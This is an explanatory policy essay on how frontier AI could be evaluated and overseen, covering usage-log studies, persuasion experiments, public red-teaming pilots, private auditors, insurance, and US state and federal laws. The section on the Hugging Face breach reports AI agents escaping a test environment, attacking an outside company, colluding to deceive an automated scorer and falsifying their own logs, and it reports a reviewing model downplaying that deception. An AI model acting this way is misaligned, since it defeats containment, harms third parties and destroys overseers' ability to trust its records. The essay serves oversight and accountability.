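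The study excluded users who said they were under 18, one of the groups people worry about most. Like any study of logs, it also had no comparison group, so it can show what people typed but not how the conversations affected them.

A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. ChatGPT may not have caused any of this distress, since people already in crisis may turn to it.

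At such low rates, small errors in the software can greatly distort the estimate. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false cases of psychosis or mania a week, most of the total. OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. Outsiders can't check the estimate because only OpenAI has the conversations. A public body could help check it without collecting its own data by sending cleared clinicians to review a sample of them under strict privacy rules.

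The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a good example of how a statistical office can track effects on work. The bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and questions one panel every two weeks, so each business answers about every twelve weeks. Since September 2023, the bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% at the start to 9.7% in early August 2025.

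Late in 2025 the bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. The share of firms reporting use was about 18% by the end of the year, but much of the jump reflects the new wording, so joining the two series would greatly overstate growth. The survey also counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI. Even so, no developer could produce this figure, because a developer has data on its own customers but not on firms that use no AI.

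The persuasion experiments by AISI and its academic partners are the clearest case of researchers establishing a cause. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants stated their views on an issue, talked with one of 19 language models set up to change their minds, and stated their views again. The experiments included control groups, so the researchers could attribute the change in opinion to the conversation.

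Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference, although many people had feared this most. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect on participants remained a month later.

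These results measure a model's effect on people who were paid to discuss politics with it. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters would have such a conversation without being paid, and on what the other side's chatbot tells them. AISI's study narrows the question considerably but cannot answer it alone, and the institute may not do the follow-up because its remit has since moved towards security.

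Experiments on slower effects are harder. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven the use. By the earlier arithmetic, a trial of this size also had about a 1% chance of including anyone who would suffer a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users.

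Government money can pay for more surveys and longer experiments, and statistical offices already have the staff and legal authority to survey firms. But funding alone won't give researchers access to a developer's logs. One model for access is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers vetted by a regulator request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The company must normally comply, but the right covers only services that the European Commission has designated. A similar rule for AI would have to deal with more intimate material, since people tell chatbots things they would never post. Researchers might have to work inside a secure facility and take out only statistics.

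### Users who are not typical adults

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Williams and Scurrell collected cases reported from 2017 to 2026, including one in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and lawsuits over an AI companion's alleged part in a fourteen-year-old's suicide. They argue that developers test products for a typical adult and then release them to everyone. Most internal testers are adults with technical jobs, who may not imagine how a child or a person with dementia would understand a reply.

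Their proposal organises evaluation around five "moderators", traits or circumstances that make a given output more harmful, and identifies which matter most at each of six stages of life.

| Moderator | What makes harm more likely | Ages at which it matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution capacity | The user misunderstands what the system is and what it knows | 0–12, 65 and over |
| Self-regulatory capacity | The user finds it hard to stop | 13–17, 65 and over |
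| Skill-formation exposure | The user hands over a task that they are still learning to do | 0–25 |
| Consequence authority | The user can turn a wrong answer into a costly decision | 18 and over |
| Social substitution | AI takes the place of human company | 8–17, 65 and over |

People over 65 have four of the five, more than any other group, but protective rules such as Britain's age-appropriate design code exist almost only for children. Williams and Scurrell want outside evaluators to test in three tiers. Simulated users of every type would probe a system continuously, experts such as child psychologists and specialists in ageing would investigate what the simulations find, and monitors would follow real use by age group after release. The last tier matters because longer sessions, for example, may be a sign of productive work among adults but of dependence among teenagers.

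They would measure coverage as the share of age and risk combinations for which an evaluator has a test, a baseline and a threshold for action. A regulator could check that figure quite easily, though a company could reach 100% with poor tests. They describe the five moderators as hypotheses that still need testing. Nobody knows, for instance, whether handing over a skill while learning it does lasting damage, because existing research covers adults who already had the skill.

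The diagnosis fits some of the cases better than others. Testing for more kinds of user would not have helped the finance employee who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake colleagues, since he was presumably a typical adult. Several other cases involve face recognition or insurance software, which are not frontier AI. The proposal is strongest for chatbots and AI companions. Monitoring by age would require companies to know their users' ages, which means collecting more personal data from the people the scheme is supposed to protect.

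### Asking the public to attack a model

Another way to involve people outside the developer is to invite the public to red-team a system, which means attacking it to find its faults. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024.

The first exercise, with NIST, was open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. They worked online, trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for the second exercise and brought them to a security conference, where they attacked office software from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide. The third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media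 Development Authority, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues, who helped to organise these events, describe the design in more detail than the results. They report that the Singapore exercise produced data for new benchmarks, which the government is developing further. Knight (2025) reports in a Wired article, *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, that participants at the conference found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data, and thought some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to apply. NIST never published its report on the event, and people involved told Wired that officials feared a clash with the incoming administration.

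The Singapore pilot is the best argument for public involvement, since a team in California can hardly know which remarks about a religious minority would cause offence in each of nine countries. A public body is also well placed to recruit widely. But the 139 successful attacks don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures. The first pilot admitted only adults, so it could not show how a child would use the meal planner. A contest that lasts days or weeks also tests only outputs, so it may find a chatbot's offensive remark about a minority but will miss a habit that forms over a year.

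### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents had done it. OpenAI therefore did not know it had an incident to report until a week after the attack peaked.

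OpenAI wrote its own account, in which it reports hiring advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The resulting paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. It found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

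The report discloses more about its terms than most do. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, earlier incidents, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

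Within those limits, the investigators had considerable access. OpenAI extended their visit to its premises from the planned two days to six when they pointed out gaps in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The first batch held only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the later, broader batch made the findings much more reliable.

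According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They also had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves.

No human could read that many transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. Its analysis sometimes reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and played down their deception. The investigators found no lies in its work, but they could not be sure they would have noticed any.

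METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI commented on drafts and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues say that the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where marked in the text. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that they worried a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction.

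### What an accident board could demand

For air accidents, by contrast, the US has an independent federal investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The president appoints its members and the Senate confirms them. Because the NTSB does not regulate airlines, it can criticise the regulator as freely as the manufacturer.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
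| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI invited them | Federal law requires it |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | The board decides |
| Evidence | Data that OpenAI supplied; interviews with willing staff | The board can inspect property, take records and issue subpoenas |
| The company's part | Supplied data, commented on drafts, could redact | Supplies experts, who work under the board's direction |
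| Afterwards | No duty on anyone to respond | The Transportation Department must answer recommendations to it within 90 days |

Federal law also bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, so companies risk less by being frank. The board can only make recommendations, and the regulator decides whether to order a repair.

An investigator with statutory power still depends on the company. The NTSB needs the manufacturer's engineers to explain the aircraft, and *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 1999), warned that these experts have a conflict of interest because their employers may face lawsuits. The board can, however, overrule them. The NTSB is also slow, often taking more than a year to publish a final report, while METR and Redwood published about six weeks after the attack ended. After a year, developers would be receiving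 lessons about a model they had already replaced.

A quick voluntary review could establish the basic facts, while a compulsory investigation could cover what the company left out of scope. To be very useful, an AI accident board would first need logs that agents cannot alter, similar to the flight recorders that the law requires large aircraft to carry. In the Hugging Face case, agents experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified passages.

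### Voluntary practices and duties to report

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) addresses part of this question. NIST, NSA and CISA, which handle standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity respectively, published its ten voluntary practices on 16 October. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security, and a near-miss as an event that came close to this. If an outsider hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the hijacking is not in itself a control incident.

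The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later stages. Developers should keep the model's weights and tamper-resistant logs, and verify the key facts with humans and with models from a different family, which would have helped at OpenAI. They should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised and, after meeting any legal duty to report, tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses. The article expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care, which would give them some force without a statute.

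The guidance offers little to someone whose relative was harmed after months of talking to a chatbot. NIST's slides for its May workshop listed encouraging delusions or self-harm among AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and unintended harm, but has not committed to it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. A stronger idea came up at the same workshop. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers.

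Some laws already require developers to report incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's code of practice, which developers may sign to show compliance, sets a deadline for the first report of two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours.

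It isn't clear whether these laws would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The EU act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased prototype drove the attack, though a released model was also involved. California's definition mostly requires death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

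A deadline would have made little difference to the public, since OpenAI came forward a day after it found the evidence and the delay came before that. A reporting system therefore has to accept reports from victims as well as developers. California law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report too.

High reporting thresholds also leave social harms uncounted. The Stanford AI Index recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, though wider press coverage could explain some of the rise. Williams and Scurrell consider such totals severe underestimates, partly because the law requires reports only of very serious events. They want regulators to use methods from epidemiology, adding up many mild reports until a pattern appears, as medicines regulators do with side effects. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion users harmed 1 in 100,000, the 12,000 cases would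 be spread over many countries, and each doctor or family would see what looked like an isolated case. Only an office that collected minor reports from all those countries, and had the right to ask the developer what the conversations contained, would be likely to connect the cases.

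## Could private auditors, licensed verifiers or insurers do the job instead?

Demanding records from every developer requires public authority, but much other evaluation work does not. Several proposals would give that work to private organisations and have the state supervise them. The proposals differ in who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who sets the standard and what happens when a developer fails to meet it.

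### Five designs

Brundage and colleagues want an industry of for-profit and nonprofit private auditors with secure access to a developer's models, records and staff. They sort audits into four levels by how far a reader can rely on the results. At the first level, the auditor depends heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The second, which they want soon for the most advanced developers, gives the auditor more access and covers the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true, for example after the developer changes a safeguard.

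The developer would usually pay for the audit, although Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Customers, insurers and government purchasers would press developers to take part. A developer that failed an audit would therefore risk only the loss of business, unless a law added a penalty.

The case against relying mainly on government audits is that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed, and that politicians may misuse an investigation. The staffing problem is less serious than it seems, because a large government could recruit the few hundred employees that Stein and colleagues estimated would be needed, if it paid enough. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

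The political worry is more serious, but using private auditors would only partly address it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which amounted to licensing without a licensing law. Officials could make the same demands after a private audit. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect a company more directly than the choice of auditor.

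Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out another design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would require each developer to buy regulation from a government-licensed private regulator. It would set the outcome it wants, and the private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving it. A regulator whose clients miss the outcome could lose its licence. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives the usual rationale that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it and that rules fixed in advance go out of date.

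Regulatory markets work well for outcomes that a government can count. With self-driving cars, the government could soon tell good regulators from bad ones by comparing crashes per million miles. But if no attack with an AI-designed pathogen has ever happened, a careless regulator has the same record as a careful one. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the technical knowledge that regulatory markets were supposed to make less necessary.

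*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify that a developer has met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers are protected from tort suits (claims for damages) over what users do with their models, but not from civil-rights or consumer-protection law. Developers that don't take part can still be sued as they can now. The certificate covers the company instead of a single model, because developers change their models almost weekly. The private bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

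Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, objects in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that such a scheme mostly acts after harm has occurred. The certifying body has no legal power to stop a launch, and developers who believe their next model will transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit. Leicht also warns that the scheme would give legislators a reason not to clarify liability law, because it attracts developers only while liability is unpredictable. He would accept private governance only if the state also expanded its own capacity.

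His first objection is the strongest for catastrophic risks. A developer's liability is limited in practice to what it owns, so the incentive Ball describes stops growing once the potential damages exceed that amount, even though the public most needs stronger incentives for harms of that size.

LawAI's preferred alternative is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer would examine the developer before agreeing on a price, and could refuse to cover a reckless one. The developer would still pay the insurer, and would probably choose it, but a lenient insurer would lose its own money when it was wrong. An auditor that misjudges a developer loses only its reputation, unless someone can sue it.

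Finally, a company can invite evaluators to work inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These are only pledges, and a company that invites evaluators can presumably ask them to leave.

Bank regulators have long kept their own examiners on site at large banks. The banks cannot dismiss these examiners, but that does not guarantee independence. In a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would have less protection against pressure to defer if they had no public employer to back them.

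| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who sets the standard | What follows a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private audit | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Standards bodies, ideally with final approval by government | Lost customers or contracts |
| Regulatory market | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Government sets outcomes, private regulators set the rules | Sanctions from the private regulator, which can lose its own licence |
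| Opt-in certification | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Private bodies under government oversight | No protection from certain lawsuits |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer, through its premium | Usually the developer | The insurer, above a legal minimum of cover | A higher premium, or no cover and so no right to operate |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Criticism, if the evaluators are free to publish |

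### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In every row of the table, the developer normally has some say over who checks it. AI Frontiers describes this as the central flaw of licensed verifiers. The best experimental evidence on the problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Larger polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. The study randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the others under the old one.

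Under the new system, auditors could no longer profit by pleasing a plant. A lottery assigned auditors to plants, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Soon after the audits, independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. The improvement also appeared among audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so it came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest firms.

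The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. This is a modest effect. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of this size would move a plant in the middle past about 8% of the others.

The researchers introduced the lottery, the central fund and the repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Honest reports also mattered to the plants because the regulator could shut a plant down. In a second Gujarat trial, published in 2018, the same economists doubled the rate of government inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. They assigned the extra inspections at random, and these found fewer extreme offenders than the inspections the regulator targeted itself. Extra inspections do little good if nobody acts on the findings or if inspectors are sent to the wrong places.

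### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same for AI, but the remedy is harder to apply. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney a few days later and expect a similar reading. But a second AI evaluator might search for hidden behaviour for a month and find nothing, and that would not show that the first evaluator was careless.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that an auditor gains g by writing a flattering report and loses L if someone exposes it. Let q be the chance that someone rechecks the audit and d the chance that a recheck exposes a bad one. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if

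q × d × L > g

If officials recheck 20% of audits and a recheck exposes nine bad audits in ten, the penalty has to be more than 5.6 times the gain to deter a bad audit. If a recheck exposes only one in five, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain. These detection rates are invented to illustrate how a system that works for chimneys could fail for AI. Because there are few AI developers, a government could afford to recheck every audit. The penalty would then have to be more than five times the gain, even if a recheck exposed only one bad audit in five.

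The lottery is less useful when there are few evaluators, however. Gujarat had many audit firms and hundreds of plants. If only three evaluators can test frontier models well, each developer knows it will meet all of them again and has a reason to win their goodwill by offering them other contracts. To remove that incentive, a central fund would have to supply most of an evaluator's income. Even then, an evaluator that wants access for its own research needs the developer's goodwill. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach felt a similar pressure, even though METR took no payment.

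Access also differs, because a factory cannot easily hide its chimney, whereas an AI developer decides which models, logs and documents an evaluator sees unless the law specifies them. The Gujarat trial is therefore good reason to expect that paying evaluators centrally would make them more candid, but it is not a basis for estimating how much more.

Supporters of private verification have responses to the conflict-of-interest objection. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Ball expects competition between private bodies to improve their methods and says his scheme has safeguards against a race to the bottom.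 A government that authorises such a body could presumably also withdraw the authorisation, which would give developers that rely on its certificates a reason not to choose a lax one.

These measures would help, but most would limit the conflict without removing it. Even if fees could not depend on the result, a developer could still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Reputation is an uncertain safeguard too. Leicht gives the example of credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis and faced serious scrutiny only afterwards. The Gujarat reforms went further than most of these measures because plants no longer controlled who audited them or how much the auditor was paid.

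### Can insurers price a rare catastrophe?

Insurance can work well as private regulation. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and each explosion it prevented saved it a claim. Boilers burst often enough for the company to learn which defects were dangerous. Insurers could learn about some AI failures in the same way, such as an agent deleting a customer's files or a chatbot giving wrong advice about a refund.

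A catastrophe offers no such record. Suppose that five developers have operated for five years without one, which gives 25 developer-years of experience. The highest yearly chance p that this record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, solves

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05

which gives about 11%. The true chance could be 11% a year or practically nothing. For $10 billion of cover, the fair yearly premium could therefore be as much as $1.1 billion or close to zero. It would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, and by then the models would bear no resemblance to those that began the record.

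An insurer can set prices using expert judgement and test results instead of past claims, as insurers do for some other new risks. It might pay for good evaluations to do this, which would add private money to the market. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If its policy is limited to $1 billion and a disaster would cost the public $100 billion, it bears 1% of the harm and has far too little reason to pay for a test that would prevent the disaster.

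Insurers are also tempted to underprice rare losses, because they can collect premiums for years before one occurs. AIG did something similar, selling protection on mortgage securities for small fees until the US government had to rescue it in 2008. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year, but AI losses could arrive together, since a single flaw may affect every customer of a model or several models that share a method.

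Some insurers seem reluctant to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from policies. They also want government contracts to require frontier developers to hold explicit cover, since a general business policy may leave it unclear who would pay.

A government can step in when private insurance runs out, as Congress did for nuclear power. In 1957, American insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million more from public funds. Today each site's operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance. Beyond that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the cost of an accident at any of them, up to roughly $16 billion in total. The act caps the industry's liability there and leaves Congress to decide how to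 pay for anything more.

A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. The pool could be large, because several of the companies are very rich, but it would still be limited. The government would have to set the minimum cover, check that the insurers could pay, and decide who bears the remaining loss. Insurance against catastrophes is therefore a useful addition to a safety standard, but a poor way to work out what the standard should be.

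### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Two leading developers published plans for federal regulation within eight days of each other in June 2026. Both plans include outside auditors or evaluators and give the government a larger role than the purely private designs do. The plans differ mainly on who can stop a release.

OpenAI's plan would make an evaluation by CAISI (now CAISSI) mandatory before the release of the most capable models. The agency could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to the plan as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Khan points out that a deadline would also let a developer go ahead if the agency did not finish in time, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staffing. A developer that released a model against officials' public advice could still lose customers, and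 it could be sued, since the plan includes no general exemption from liability. But the plan states liability as a single principle and leaves the details to others.

Large developers would also hire a private auditor every year. Khan notes that this audit would test whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. A company with a weak framework could pass. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version of the report with a regulator, who could check what the public version left out.

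Timing is another difficulty. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but there is no agreed way yet to measure some of those risks, such as loss of control over a model. If Congress removed the state laws before the federal agency had working methods, there would be a period with neither.

In September, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory regulation with shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists evaluation gates before deployment among OpenAI's requests. This implies that a model could be held back, but OpenAI still presented its June plan as the way forward, so it is unclear whether it now wants an evaluator with the power to block deployment.

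Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of models that do not meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework published by Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

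The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. The company could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. A government agency could seek fines, prohibit further releases until the company corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, limit the use of models already on the market.

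Anthropic offers this power as one of several options, with safeguards that could narrow it considerably. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, and it might be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. The list includes missing reports, an evaluator that is unqualified, biased, or without enough time or access, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the evaluator.

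If a legislature adopted that last safeguard, the agency could block a model only if the developer or its evaluator had said it was dangerous, or if the paperwork or the review was defective. The judgment of the agency's own scientists would not be enough. A lenient evaluator would do more damage than it does today, because its clean report would remove the agency's main ground for acting.

Anthropic suggests remedies like those in Gujarat. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, officials could rate them, and a lottery could assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. The scheme would not require these remedies, although the power to block would depend on them. Anthropic also wants government to be able to do the evaluators' work itself, and accepts that a public agency might eventually replace them.

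Both plans concentrate on catastrophic risks. Khan observes that OpenAI's plan leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, the concerns behind most AI regulation. The obligations for developers in Anthropic's plan cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Neither plan would provide for tracking social effects, which private actors also neglect.

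### What governments have adopted

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

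The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and writes the framework the auditor checks it against. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. It is trivial for the largest developers, for whom the publicity may matter more.

California passed two related laws on 9 September. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as payment does not depend on the findings. It must manage its conflicts of interest, and the agency must draw up procedures for suspending or removing verifiers.

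An early version of the bill offered developers a shield from tort claims, much as Ball proposed. A later one, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law has neither. In a lawsuit over harm, a court may consider that a developer had an audit, but the audit does not settle the case. This avoids giving companies immunity in return for a lenient certificate, but leaves them little reason to take part.

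The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors instead of developers. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit needed to comply with California law must first join a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work, must describe the limits of each audit, and must keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

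An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version only forbids people to seek or accept such a job while working on the audit. The law still keeps a company's former employees from auditing their own recent work there for 12 months. It provides for investigations after complaints but does not require officials to recheck a sample of audits, which was part of what worked in Gujarat. Running the register could still be fairly expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5–10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

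Connecticut has also created a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. According to AI Frontiers, certificates from these organisations will help companies in court without giving them full immunity. In Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while Illinois counts one only if it kills or injures someone. The federal definition would therefore better fit an event like the Hugging Face breach.

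The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much looser. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could also meet its commitment by hiring a friendly auditor.

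### Tasks that remain with the state

Even a government that preferred private checkers wherever possible would have several things to do itself or to make sure that someone did:

- **Deciding how much risk is acceptable.** A private body can draft a standard, but the people whom a catastrophe would harm are mostly not its customers.
- **Making every developer take part.** Voluntary certification and embedded evaluators miss the company that declines, which may be the one that most needs checking.
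- **Securing access.** Auditors and insurers can assess only what they see, and a developer with something to hide will not show it by choice.
- **Licensing the checkers and removing bad ones.** This is necessary whether they are auditors, private regulators or insurers, and an insurer must also show that it can pay.
- **Keeping developers from buying a favourable result.** A central fund, a lottery and repeat checks can do this, but someone independent has to run them and have the technical staff to judge the work.
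- **Handling state secrets.** A government may hire cleared contractors, but it decides what they may know and has to interpret some of their findings.
- **Stopping or reversing a dangerous release.** An auditor can warn and an insurer can withdraw cover, but only a public authority can turn either into an enforceable order.
- **Dealing with harm that nobody else will pay for.** This includes losses beyond any insurance, and slow effects on society that no developer, customer or insurer has much reason to study.

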